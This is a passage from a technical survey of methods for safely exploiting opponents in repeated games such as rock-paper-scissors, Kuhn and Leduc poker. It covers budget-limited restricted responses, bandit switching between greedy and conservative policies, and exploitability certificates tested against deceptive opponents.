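| 6 | 1 | paper | scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | even mix | scissors | 0 | 0 |

The deceiver loses one point by passing and another by playing rock against paper, then wins both back with scissors. The modeler then returns to the even mix, so the deceiver recovers at most the points it lost.

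The modeler can use the budget in different ways. One version, called *risk what you've won in expectation*, plays the most profitable strategy the budget allows in every round. Another plays an equilibrium strategy until the budget covers the exploitability of a full best response. A third waits until late in the match, when the budget is large enough to exploit the opponent for all the remaining rounds.

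In poker, the modeler sees only how the opponent played the cards it was dealt. To calculate the budget, the modeler assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible with every other hand and in every situation that did not arise, so it counts only the mistakes it has seen. This assumption keeps the guarantee but makes the budget grow more slowly than the opponent's true losses.

### Games without gifts

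In plain rock-paper-scissors, every action is a best response to the even mix, so no action is a gift and the budget stays at zero. A modeler that keeps the full guarantee must therefore play the even mix forever, even against an opponent who has played rock a thousand times. In games without gifts, a deceiver can teach a false pattern without any expected loss. The modeler cannot tell whether the opponent really favors rock or is preparing to switch to scissors, and betting on either would give up the full guarantee.

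Honest betting isn't a gift in the betting game either, because no other plan does better against a modeler that calls half the time. The modeler therefore has to keep calling half the time. A bettor who checked every hand would average 0.5 points instead of 0.75, and the modeler could then risk the extra 0.25 points per hand on trying to exploit that bettor.

To exploit opponents in such games, a modeler has to accept some possible loss. McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Policy Selection* does this by also adding a small, shrinking allowance to the modeler's budget each round. They set the allowance in round *t* to β/*t*, where β is the difference between the game value and the lowest possible payoff. In the worst case, the modeler's total expected loss equals the sum of the allowances. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so a deceiver can win about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds and under 10 over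 10,000. The average loss per round shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer, but the method is fully safe only in the limit of an endless match.

Accepting that small loss gives the modeler much more freedom. With an allowance of 1, it can play a full best response in the first round, and it then adds its expected winnings to the budget. If the model is good, the budget soon grows large enough that the limit no longer restricts its play.

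McCracken and Bowling added the method to 24 programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition. Each played 1,000 rounds against every other entrant, and the tournament ran 50 times. Fifteen programs scored significantly more with the method than without it. Four scored less, but none of the declines was statistically significant. Every program finished with a positive total, including five that had lost points without the method. Weak programs gained the most because their models were wrong most often.

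### When the safe strategy is only approximate

The gift method needs an exact equilibrium strategy, but for large games programs have only approximate ones. Jeary and Turrini replace the game value in the budget formula with the worst-case payoff of the program's approximate strategy. This guarantees that the program never averages less than that worst-case payoff, a property they call *prime-safety*.

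They tested this in two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. To imitate the errors of large poker programs, they solved smaller games and applied the solutions to the larger ones. The figures below are average winnings per hand in the six-card game, over matches of 1,000 hands, for the version that risks its expected winnings in every round. The moving player is at a disadvantage and loses about 0.061 per hand even when both players play perfectly.

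| Opponent | Near-exact strategy | With exploitation | Strategy from a three-card game | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.141 | 0.270 | 0.036 | 0.481 |
| Random for 100 hands, then a best response | −0.041 | −0.035 | −0.085 | −0.047 |
| Equilibrium | −0.061 | −0.061 | −0.071 | −0.062 |

With exploitation, the worse strategy won more from the random opponent than the better one did. The worse strategy guarantees −0.098 a hand, compared with −0.061 for the better one. When an opponent fails to take full advantage of the strategy's flaws, the program's budget grows and it can take bigger risks. A deceiver could win back all of the program's extra winnings and hold it to −0.098 a hand.

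The opponent that plays randomly for 100 hands and then switches to a best response resembles a deceiver, and exploiting it was still profitable. But it loses a lot in those 100 hands by giving the agent many gifts. The test doesn't cover a deceiver who can mislead the agent while losing little.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, start from a similar observation and cite deceptive adversaries as one reason for their work. In a large game, even a program that doesn't try to exploit anyone is somewhat exploitable, because nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. They argue that demanding the safety of an exact equilibrium is therefore too strict, and propose a standard they call *adaptation safety*.

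### Computing safe responses during play

A restricted response covers the whole game, so the program must recompute the entire response whenever the model changes, which takes too long in a large game. Strong poker programs instead compute their strategy during the hand, for the *subgame* that starts from the current situation.

*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* describes safe exploitation search, a 2022 method that brings the trade-off into this kind of search. The method moves smoothly between cautious search and full exploitation of the model, with an upper limit on exploitability. Unlike the limit on a restricted response, this one depends on how accurately the program estimates the real opponent's chance of reaching each situation. If the estimate is bad enough, the paper's theorem gives no limit. Ge and colleagues object that the method may not always guarantee safety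 or raise profits.

Other programs look only a few moves ahead and use an estimated value for everything after that. These estimates normally assume that both players will play well, so the program can't exploit the opponent's later mistakes. A depth-limited method from 2025, which builds on the restricted Nash response, replaces the single estimate with a table. Each player has a small set of strategies for the rest of the game, and the table gives the payoff for every pair of strategies. To exploit an opponent, the program replaces the opponent's set with the modeled strategy. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the program's winnings against opponents whose mistakes came after the point where the search stopped.

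### Other games and other measures of loss

In a general-sum game, a self-interested opponent may do the modeler less harm than a spiteful or mistaken one. In the Up and Down game of the first section, a row player who commits to Down gets 3 if the column player best-responds with Right, but only 1 if the column player plays Left out of spite or by mistake. The *restricted Stackelberg response with safety*, a method from 2017, therefore accounts for an opponent that follows the prediction, one that best-responds to the modeler, and one that does the modeler the most harm. The modeler supplies two numbers, its confidence in the prediction and the amount it is willing to risk in the worst case.

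*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) applies the trade-off to agents that infer their opponent's type. It measures loss against what the modeler could have earned by knowing the opponent's true strategy, rather than against the game value. In matching pennies, where a player wins or loses 1, suppose the modeler best-responds to its belief with probability λ and tosses a fair coin otherwise. If the opponent always plays heads and the modeler expects heads, it earns λ on average, which is 1 − λ less than the maximum of 1. If it expects tails, it earns −λ on average and falls short by 1 + λ. With λ at 0.3, the shortfalls are 0.7 and 1.3.

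No strategy in matching pennies can improve one of these figures without worsening the other. Mixing the best response with equilibrium play is therefore optimal, although it was wasteful in rock-paper-scissors. With only two actions, the modeler can play one more often only by taking probability from the other. The third action in rock-paper-scissors let the modeler choose where to take that probability from, which doubled its gain at the same risk.

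## Switching between a greedy and a conservative policy

A restricted response builds some caution into every move. A modeler can instead keep two complete policies and choose one before each game. The *greedy policy* best-responds to the opponent model, while the *conservative policy* ignores the model and guards against the worst case. The modeler needs a rule for switching between them, and a deceiver will try to make it choose the greedy policy at the wrong time.

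### Six ways to use one prediction

Iocaine Powder, which Dan Egnor wrote for a 1999 rock-paper-scissors tournament, was an early program that switched strategies based on results. According to MetaFilter's *Iocaine Powder* (2019), it accounted for opponents that knew its strategy, and for opponents that also knew about this precaution.

Suppose the program's predictor outputs rock as the opponent's next move. The program can reply with paper, but an opponent that foresees paper will play scissors, so the program should play rock. An opponent that foresees rock will play paper, which the program can beat with scissors. One more step leads back to paper, because the game has only three moves, so this reasoning gives three possible replies. The opponent may also be running the same predictor on the program's own moves, which gives three more. *Rock paper scissors algorithms* therefore counts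 six ways to use each predictor. Iocaine Powder tracked how well each of these ways would have done so far and favored the ones with the best record.

According to the competition report that Boing Boing (2002) quotes, it won all 25 tournaments of the open competition and finished first in each of six further sets of 25 tournaments, called "Best of the Best".

A false pattern hurts only the options that rely on it, so a program like this can switch to another option when one starts to lose. But choosing the option with the best record is still follow the leader, applied to options instead of actions, so a deceiver that knows the scoring rule can still work out the next move. Adding the even mix as an option would give the program a safe fallback, but the program would choose it only when the other options had losing records.

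In rock-paper-scissors, a program sees the opponent's move and can calculate what every option would have earned. In poker, it often learns only the result of the policy it used. Maîtrepierre, Mary and Munos, in *Adaptive play in Texas Hold'em Poker*, handle this with a bandit algorithm called UCB. Their program has several methods for updating its beliefs about the opponent's hand, each leading to a different strategy, and UCB picks the strategy with the highest plausible average return. UCB suits strategies whose average returns stay the same, but a deceiver can change those returns on purpose.

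### GSCU step by step

*Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) combines a learned opponent model with a bandit algorithm that allows for changing returns. Most of the work in its method, GSCU, takes place before the match.

GSCU first turns each opponent policy into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that describes how the policy behaves. To learn these embeddings, Fu and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses examples of a policy's behavior into an embedding, and the decoder uses the embedding to predict what that policy would do.

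Reinforcement learning then trains a single response policy that takes the embedding as an extra input. Earlier methods prepared a separate best response for each of a limited number of opponents. A policy that changes with the embedding can also be useful against an opponent that falls between the training examples.

During the match, GSCU keeps a posterior over embeddings. An embedding gains probability when the decoder, given that embedding, predicts the actions the opponent took. The greedy policy responds to the posterior's average embedding, so GSCU doesn't have to classify the opponent as one particular type.

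This posterior still compares only opponents that the embeddings can represent, so it can settle on a wrong answer if a deceiver's strategy isn't among them, as it did with a list of types. Finding good embeddings is itself a research problem. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues compare several ways to build them for Kuhn and Leduc poker.

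Finally, the bandit algorithm EXP3 chooses between the greedy and the conservative policy for each *episode*. An episode is one complete play of the game, which in Kuhn poker would normally be one hand.

### How EXP3 makes the choice

*Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2015) describes the algorithm. For each option *i*, EXP3 keeps an estimate *Gᵢ* of the total return that the option would have earned if the player had used it in every episode. With *K* options, it chooses option *i* with probability

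*pᵢ* = (1 − γ) × exp(η*Gᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(η*Gⱼ*) + γ/*K*.

The first part favors options with high estimated totals, as Hedge does, and η sets how strongly. The second part guarantees that the player keeps trying every option. In GSCU, *K* is 2, so with γ at 0.1, each policy always has at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen.

After an episode, EXP3 divides the return by the probability of the option it chose and adds the result to that option's estimate. Suppose EXP3 chooses the conservative policy with 10 percent probability, and the policy returns 0.5 whenever it is chosen. Its estimate rises by 5 in those episodes and doesn't change in the others, so the average increase is 0.5 per episode, which is what the policy would have returned if EXP3 had chosen it every time.

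Despite GSCU's name, EXP3 chooses between the two policies using only their returns, not the width of the posterior. If a deceiver has made the model confident and wrong, the greedy policy starts to lose and EXP3 shifts toward the conservative one, however narrow the posterior is. EXP3 becomes greedier when the model's responses happen to win, even if the model is very uncertain.

Relying on returns protects the modeler when it is confident but wrong about its opponent, but ignores useful information. EXP3 starts with both policies equally likely, so GSCU plays greedily about half the time at the start of a match, when it has the least evidence about its opponent.

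### What the bounds promise

Fu and colleagues define regret as

*R* = max over π of Σⱼ [ *u*(π, *oⱼ*) − *u*(πⱼ, *oⱼ*) ],

where πⱼ is the modeler's policy in episode *j*, *oⱼ* is the opponent's policy in that episode and *u* is the modeler's expected return. This is external regret with whole policies in place of single actions. They prove that over *T* episodes GSCU's regret is at most

3.1√(Δ*T*) + min(regret of always being greedy, regret of always being conservative).

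The proof accounts for two reasons GSCU can fall short. The first term covers the time EXP3 takes to find the better of the two policies, and the second covers the loss that arises because neither policy is the best possible. The factor of 3.1 matches the standard guarantee for EXP3, 2.63√(*TK* ln *K*) for returns between 0 and 1, when *K* is 2.

The bound guarantees that switching is not much worse than the better of the two policies, but not that it beats that policy. This is useful because the modeler doesn't know in advance which policy is better. If both do badly against some opponent, GSCU's regret can be large too.

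The role of Δ needs care. If it is the range of possible returns, the formula cannot hold in all units. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies every regret by 100, but √Δ by only 10. Rescaling the standard EXP3 guarantee gives 3.1Δ√*T* instead, which is the same when returns lie between 0 and 1. In Kuhn poker a player can win or lose at most $2 a hand, so the range is 4. The two versions allow these losses from switching:

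| Hands | 3.1√(Δ*T*), dollars per hand | 3.1Δ√*T*, dollars per hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.196 | 0.392 |
| 10,000 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.039 |

The game value in Kuhn poker is 1/18 of a dollar (about $0.056) per hand in favor of the player who acts second. The bound falls below this after about 12,500 hands for the first version and about 50,000 for the second. In a shorter match, the second player could lose its whole advantage without violating the guarantee.

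Fu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the greedy policy's expected return. Such bounds generally depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose that, whichever response the modeler plays, replacing the modeled opponent with the real one changes the outcome of at most 5 percent of hands. If payoffs span a range of $4, the greedy policy earns at most $0.20 a hand less from the real opponent than from the modeled one. It falls at most $0.40 short of a perfect best response, because the model can also undervalue the best response by up to $0.20. This guarantee is weak even for a fairly accurate model, since a perfect best response earned only $0.576 a hand against the random opponents in Ganzfried's experiment. A deceiver can make the error much larger than 5 percent.

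The conservative policy protects the modeler more dependably. If it is an equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game, a modeler that uses EXP3 to switch policies averages at least the game value minus EXP3's regret, even against a deceiver that reacts to every move.

### The experiments

Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker and in predator-prey, a simulated chase, against four kinds of opponent: policies seen in training, unseen policies, a mixture of both, and opponents that adapt during play. They report that GSCU did better than the leading earlier methods.

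The adaptive opponents are the most similar to a deceiver. Fu and colleagues give them five starting policies, a small sample of the ways a match could begin. An adaptive opponent also doesn't have to plan ahead. It may just improve against the play it has just met, whereas a deceiver accepts losses now to change how the modeler plays later. Success against adaptive opponents is therefore weak evidence of success against deceptive ones.

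### Luring the bandit

Suppose a deceiver knows everything about the modeler except the outcome of EXP3's random choices. The conservative policy breaks even in every episode, and the deceiver can make the greedy policy either win or lose a point. The match lasts 10,000 episodes, and EXP3 uses its standard settings for that length. The figures below are approximate averages.

The deceiver first lets the greedy policy win for 1,000 episodes. The chance that EXP3 chooses it rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the modeler gains about 730 points. Then the deceiver starts beating the greedy policy. Because the greedy policy has such a good record, EXP3 takes another 1,000 episodes to bring the chance back to 50 percent, and the modeler loses about 730 points during those episodes.

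The deceiver has therefore only recovered the points it gave away. The bandit's delay is long because the deceiver gave up so many points during the lure. If the deceiver had skipped the lure and beaten the greedy policy from the first episode, it would have won about 350 points over the match. It wins slightly less when it starts with the lure, because it has fewer episodes left to win.

In the betting game, the deceiver taught a false pattern by betting honestly and lost nothing by it. But a bandit that chooses policies by their returns becomes greedier only if the greedy policy earns more than the conservative one, and in a zero-sum game the deceiver has to lose that extra amount.

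The delay can still help a deceiver that is satisfied with taking back everything the modeler wins, so that modeling brings no benefit, or one that cares more about some episodes than others. The pool shark from the first section loses low-stakes games and wins high-stakes ones. A bandit that counts wins and losses instead of money would be most likely to choose the greedy policy just as the stakes went up. If the returns include the stakes, the low-stakes games barely affect the bandit's choices, but the range Δ must cover the highest-stakes game, which weakens the guarantee correspondingly.

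The guarantee is also weak for short matches. Over 100 episodes, the rescaled version in this example allows a loss of 62 points out of a possible 100.

### What an opponent would have done otherwise

External regret holds the opponent's behavior fixed, although a different policy might have caused the opponent to behave differently. *Policy regret* includes this reaction. Write *oₜ*(π) for what the opponent would have done in round *t* if the modeler had played π from the start. Policy regret is then

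max over π of Σₜ [ *u*(π, *oₜ*(π)) − *u*(πₜ, *oₜ*) ].

A modeler can have zero external regret and still have high policy regret. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the section on reinforcement learning and an opponent that cooperates until the modeler defects, then defects forever. A modeler that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in each of the next 99, for a total of −198. Cooperating against the same 100 moves would have earned −298, so its external regret is zero. But if the modeler had always cooperated, the opponent would have kept cooperating too and the modeler's total would have been −100, so its policy regret is 98.

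Policy regret also matters in zero-sum games. Return to the betting game and suppose the bettor tracks how often the modeler calls. It bets only its winning hands while the modeler calls at least one bet in 20, and bets every hand if the modeler calls less often. These are the modeler's results over 1,000 hands, compared with what it is sure of in equilibrium:

| Modeler's policy | Against a bettor that stays honest | Against this bettor |
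|---|---|---|
| Calls half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always folds | +250 | −250 |
| Calls one bet in 20 | +225 | +225 |

If the modeler calls half the time, it sees only honest bets. Judged by external regret, the best policy is then to always fold, and the modeler missed a gain of 250 points by not doing so. But always folding would have lost it 250 points, because the bettor would have changed its play. Judged by policy regret, the best policy is to call one bet in 20. Neither of GSCU's policies does this, since a best response to honest betting always folds and the equilibrium strategy calls half the time.

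No method can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. One opponent might retaliate forever if the modeler defects on its first move, and another might do so if the modeler cooperates. The modeler can't tell them apart before it moves, and it can't undo the retaliation if it chooses wrong. Any guarantee of low policy regret therefore has to assume some limit on how opponents can react.

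In *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora give an algorithm for Markov games, in which the players' moves also affect the situations they face next, against opponents that react strategically. Its policy regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, provided a condition holds that, roughly, limits how much the learner has to discover before its predictions become reliable. They find that learning how the opponent responds is essential. A modeler in the betting example would likewise have to learn how its calling rate affects the bettor's bluffing, because a record of the bettor's past actions is not enough.

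### Later ways to balance safety and profit

EXP3 guarantees low regret on average, but regret in a single match can be much higher. If EXP3 has only a 5 percent chance of choosing a policy, it multiplies that policy's return by 20 before adding it to the estimate, so a few lucky or unlucky trials can distort the comparison. The variant Exp3.P adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried, which gives a regret bound that holds with high probability.

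Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies*, use this variant against opponents that change policy, when the modeler knows only some of the policies in advance. Their method otherwise resembles GSCU. Exp3.P chooses between a "targeted" policy, which responds to the estimated opponent, and an "adversarial" one. They prove a lower bound on the targeted policy's expected reward and a bound on the method's regret, and report good results in Kuhn poker and a grid-based predator-prey game.

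In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues instead reduce how much a learner gives up to play safely. Their learner sees only the payoff of the action it takes. It loses at most a constant amount compared with one chosen safe strategy, and its regret against every other fixed strategy grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. In a zero-sum game with a value of zero, the learner can therefore limit its total expected loss to a constant and still exploit a weak opponent that doesn't change. The possible loss keeps growing with the length of the match under EXP3 and, much more slowly, under McCracken and Bowling's allowance.

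The guarantee requires a safe strategy that uses every action. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often meets this requirement, but an equilibrium strategy in poker often avoids some actions entirely. A designer could give each unused action a small probability, but that would make the strategy slightly less safe.

### Being cautious only where data is missing

GSCU chooses one policy for a whole episode. A modeler can also exploit its opponent in familiar situations and be cautious in unfamiliar ones. *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this when the modeler has recordings of an opponent but can't practice against it, like a football team studying videos of its next opponent.

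The obvious method is to train a model that imitates the recorded opponent and then train a response to it. But the model can be badly wrong in situations that are missing from the recordings, and the response may exploit weaknesses that the opponent doesn't have. Wu and colleagues instead choose the policy π that solves

max over π of min over μ of *J*(π, μ),

where *J* is the modeler's expected return and μ can be any opponent policy that agrees with the recordings. In recorded situations the modeler can rely on what it has seen, and everywhere else it prepares for the worst. The real opponent is one of the policies under consideration, so the modeler should do at least as well against it as against the worst case it trained for.

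A maze game shows the difference. Two players race along corridors, and the first to reach an end square takes that square's points from the other. Squares worth more are farther away. The modeler can head for squares worth 1, 16 or 256 points, and its opponent for squares worth 4 or 64. The opponent reaches the 64-point square first if the modeler heads for 256, and the 4-point square first if the modeler heads for 16. Otherwise the opponent stays still.

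In the recordings, the modeler's side always headed for 256, so the opponent always went for 64. A model that imitates these recordings predicts the opponent will always go for 64. The best response to that prediction is to head for 16, which is closer than 64, but the real opponent then takes the 4 and the modeler loses 4 points. The cautious method allows for this and takes the single point that the opponent can't prevent.

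In a second version, the opponent always goes for 64, and the recordings include games in which the modeler's side headed for 16. With the same settings, the same method now gets the 16 points, while a policy that ignores the recordings still gets only 1.

Nobody planted the misleading recordings in the first version, but a deceiver could. It would act harmlessly whenever it expected to be recorded, and save its real reply for when its opponent chose the response that looks good based on the recordings.

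### Constrained self-play

In large games, Wu and colleagues approximate this objective with *constrained self-play* (CSP). They train the modeler's policy together with an artificial opponent that tries to minimize the modeler's return. They penalize the artificial opponent for departing from the real opponent's recorded behavior, so it can minimize that return without penalty only in situations the recordings don't cover.

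The artificial opponent may still differ slightly from the real one in recorded situations. If δ is the largest difference in any of them, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions), the policy's worst case falls short of the best possible one by at most

*R*√(2δ) × (1 + 2γδ/(1 − γ)²),

where *R* is the largest possible return in either direction and γ is now the factor by which the game discounts each later step. With δ at 0.005 and γ at 0.9, the shortfall is at most 19 percent of *R*. With γ at 0.99, which is common in longer games, the limit is ten times *R*. Returns can't differ by more than twice *R*, so the bound then says nothing.

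The experiments are more informative. This table gives average win rates over the four or five opponents in each test. The middle column shows results for the method that imitates the recordings and then trains a response to the imitation. Self-play trains for the worst case without using the recordings.

| Test | CSP | Imitate, then respond | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runner trying to pass a blocker | 78% | 64% | 56% |
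| Football, three against one, defending | 61% | 40% | 30% |
| Football, three against one, attacking | 83% | 75% | 74% |
| Football, run, pass and shoot, defending | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| Football, counterattack, defending | 84% | 59% | 43% |

CSP also performed well with poor data. In a predator-prey test, it controlled three chasers and had only ten recorded games of the real opponent against a random player. It scored 34.6, about the same as a policy trained directly against that opponent (34.3). Self-play scored 29.7, and imitating the opponent first scored 21.3. Even with 100 recordings of games against a skilled player, imitating first scored only 27.8, still below self-play, which doesn't use the recordings.

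Wu and colleagues found that CSP also beat restricted responses in predator-prey at every value of *p* they tried. They did not compare it with Johanson and Bowling's data biased responses, which also become more cautious where there are few observations. The result is therefore stronger evidence for taking account of missing data than for choosing CSP over other methods that do so.

CSP assumes that the opponent will keep acting as it did in the recordings. It prepares for situations the recordings leave out, but not for a deceiver that behaves consistently in a situation throughout the recordings and then changes its behavior there once the match begins. Wu and colleagues leave changing opponents to future work and suggest training cautious responses to several types of opponent, then choosing among them during the match by posterior probability.

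## Confirming mistakes and auditing each response before it is played

The switching rules in the previous section relied on past returns or recordings, both of which a deceiver can shape. A newer method uses the opponent's record to propose a response but not to judge it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, a July 2026 preprint by Boning Li and Longbo Huang, calls this method CS-RNR, for "confidence-scheduled restricted responses." Once the data confirm that the opponent is making a mistake, the program computes a response and the most that any opponent could win against it. It plays the response only if that amount is within a budget.

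### Intervals that stay valid however often they are checked

A modeler checks its data throughout a match, and ordinary statistical tests don't allow for that. If it runs a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after every observation instead of just once, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest opponent at least once rises to about 37 percent over 100 observations and more than 50 percent over 1,000. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps analyzing data until something looks significant.

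A *confidence sequence* avoids the problem. It gives a new interval after each observation, and the chance that any of these intervals ever misses the true frequency is at most a chosen level, such as 5 percent. However, the intervals are wider. The table compares an ordinary 95 percent interval, for a frequency near one half, with the interval that CS-RNR's formula gives in Leduc hold'em. The CS-RNR interval is wider partly because the program monitors 30 frequencies and divides the 5 percent among them.

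| Observations | Ordinary interval | CS-RNR's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 10 points | ± 23 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points | ± 7 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1 point | ± 2.4 points |

The 30 frequencies come from 12 groups of similar decisions, such as facing a raise while holding a pair. For each group, the program has the equilibrium frequency of each action. It confirms a mistake only when the whole interval lies more than 10 points from that equilibrium frequency.

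Suppose equilibrium play folds 20 percent of the time in one group, and the opponent has folded 70 times out of 100. The interval runs from 47 to 93 percent, entirely above the range from 10 to 30 percent, so the program confirms that this opponent folds too much. If the opponent had folded 50 times, the interval would have started at 27 percent, overlapping that range, and the program would have kept waiting.

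The program then builds its opponent model from the end of the interval nearest equilibrium. In the example, the model folds 27 percentage points more often than equilibrium play, although the opponent's record shows a difference of 50. The program adds the 27 points to the equilibrium folding rate of every hand in the group. If it set every hand to 47 percent instead, the opponent would seem to fold too rarely with a hand that equilibrium play folds 60 percent of the time. In groups without a confirmed mistake, the model plays the equilibrium strategy.

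The 5 percent limit on false alarms assumes that the opponent never changes strategy. A deceiver can repeat a real mistake until the program confirms it and then stop making it, so the program needs a second safeguard.

### Auditing the response

The program uses the cautious model to compute restricted responses, with *p* ranging from 0 to 0.9. It does this six times in an 800-hand match, first after hand 40 and last after hand 640. Each time, it recomputes its response at the current *p* with the updated model. If that response is over budget, it lowers *p*. Otherwise, it tries up to two higher values.

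For each candidate, the program searches the whole game for the opponent strategy that wins the most against that candidate. This gives the candidate's exact exploitability, which Li and Huang call its *certificate*. The program discards any candidate whose certificate exceeds the budget. If a candidate passes, the program plays it unchanged until the next checkpoint, because any adjustment would invalidate the certificate.

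The proof that this limits losses takes two lines. Let σ be the strategy the program plays, *B* its certificate, ε the budget and *v* the program's game value, so that the opponent's game value is −*v*. For every opponent strategy *o*,

*u*_opponent(σ, *o*) ≤ −*v* + *B*,

*u*_program(σ, *o*) = −*u*_opponent(σ, *o*) ≥ *v* − *B* ≥ *v* − ε.

The first line is the definition of *B*, and the second uses the fact that the game is zero-sum. The opponent model appears in neither. The program used the model to find σ, but *B* depends only on σ and the rules of the game. A false model can therefore lead the program to an unprofitable response, but not to one that loses more than ε a hand on average. This remains true if the deceiver knows σ and changes its own strategy every hand. (The program calculates the game value only approximately, and any error adds to the possible loss.)

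Johanson and colleagues had already measured exploitability to choose *p* when they prepared their poker responses. CS-RNR does so during the match, for each new response. The check is fast if the game is small enough. In Leduc, it takes about 3 milliseconds, while computing the response takes 6.6 seconds.

### Results against opponents that don't change

Li and Huang tested CS-RNR in Leduc against 24 fixed opponents. Twelve played the equilibrium strategy apart from one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand to a bet. The other twelve departed from equilibrium across all their decisions but made no glaring mistakes. Each match lasted 800 hands, with 10 runs per opponent and a budget of 0.15 chips a hand.

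One rival method, an all-or-nothing gate, plays the equilibrium strategy until it detects a possible mistake by the opponent. It then tries a best response on about one hand in ten, and switches to that response completely once the trial hands have clearly made money. Another, a simple mixture, plays a best response to CS-RNR's own model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. The gains below are average chips per hand above the game value during the last fifth of each match.

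| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 0.034 | 11 | not checked |

CS-RNR gained about six times as much as the gate, which lost to three opponents because it kept losing chips on inconclusive trial hands. The simple mixture gained slightly more than CS-RNR, but it could have lost up to 2.04 chips a hand, almost 14 times the budget. Since the mixture plays the best response only half the time, that response's exploitability must have been at least 4.08 chips a hand.

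A best response to a nearly perfect opponent can be as exploitable as one to a terrible opponent, because it plays extreme strategies in response to tiny differences. In one comparison, the best response to the mildest opponent had an exploitability of 3.01. Restricted responses avoid most of this exploitability. Against an opponent that called too much, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 captured 46 percent of the best response's gain with 6 percent of its exploitability.

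Adjusting *p* during the match earned only slightly more than fixing it at 0.5, but nothing kept the fixed version within the budget. In a smaller test with six of the opponents, a fixed *p* of 0.7 earned more and reached an exploitability of 0.248. CS-RNR's caution also limited its earnings to less than a fifth of what a best response to the true strategies would have earned.

In Liar's Dice the same method gained 0.181 a hand, compared with 0.031 for the gate, and its exploitability never exceeded 0.003. Opponents reveal their dice at the end of every hand, so the program can count their mistakes exactly.

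### A decoy, then punishment

None of those opponents tried to deceive the program, so Li and Huang added three that changed their play on purpose. The first began with a decoy, a large weakness spread over many of its decisions. The program confirmed the weakness and raised *p* to exploit it. The opponent then abandoned the decoy and played a best response to whatever strategy the program was using.

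CS-RNR's losses averaged 0.009 chips a hand over the match. The same program without a budget, which was free to play a full best response, lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand, and its expected loss reached 3.24 chips on some hands. At those average rates, the losses over 800 hands are about 7 chips with the budget and 1,000 without it.

The program counts actions from the first hand and never resets the counts, so the decoy hands continued to support the false model after the switch. The budget limited the loss because each response had passed the audit before the program played it.

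The second opponent knew the program's strategy and played a best response to it on every hand, so it needed no decoy. Without the budget, the program lost 1.79 chips a hand, 128 times as much as with it. The budgeted program's worst hand had an expected loss of 0.0633, exactly the most its certificate allowed at that point, so the guaranteed limit can be reached in play.

The third opponent played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then began to make large mistakes. Its good record delayed detection, so the program stayed with equilibrium play. The program missed a chance to profit from the mistakes but took no risk.

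The three tests covered 12,000 hands of Leduc, with five 800-hand matches against each opponent. Li and Huang repeated the tests in Liar's Dice and in a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three. In all 36,000 hands, the program's expected loss stayed within its certificate, allowing for a numerical error of 0.005 chips. The proof already guarantees this, so the audit mainly checks that the software does what the proof assumes.

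The decoy test was fairly easy because the opponent followed a script and did not search for the plan that would win the most over the whole match. In the three Leduc tests, the program's certificate never rose above 0.069, less than half the budget of 0.15, but a better deceiver might push it closer to that limit. The guarantee allows a loss of 0.15 chips on every hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands. Unlike the gift method, it allows this even if the opponent hasn't given anything away first.

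### Why confirmation is slow

Small mistakes take a long time to confirm. Suppose an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time when equilibrium play would take it 10 percent of the time. The program needs about 860 observations by CS-RNR's formula, or around a thousand according to Li and Huang, before the interval is clear of the margin. An 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 observations per group.

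As a result, CS-RNR acted against only two of the twelve opponents whose mistakes were spread out. In longer matches, with a different interval formula and a 5-point margin, it acted against five of them within 2,400 hands and seven within 5,000. A response can pass the audit without being profitable, and two of the seven lost about 0.002 chips a hand.

Slow confirmation also protects the program from subtle decoys. For the Liar's Dice version of the decoy test, Li and Huang had to choose an opponent with a fairly obvious weakness, because the program would not have detected a milder weakness in 800 hands.

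A program can miss even large blunders if they are rare. In the five-rank game, Li and Huang *pre-registered* twelve blunder-prone opponents, fixing the list and the admission rules before comparing the methods. Three opponents qualified. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand from each, but CS-RNR won nothing from any of them. These three blundered only when they held a pair and faced a bet, which happened too rarely for CS-RNR to confirm the mistake.

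The admission rules made this result likely, because an opponent qualified only if short samples of play usually contained little or no data about the situation in which it blundered. The test therefore shows that CS-RNR misses rare blunders, but gives little evidence of how it would handle common ones in a larger game.

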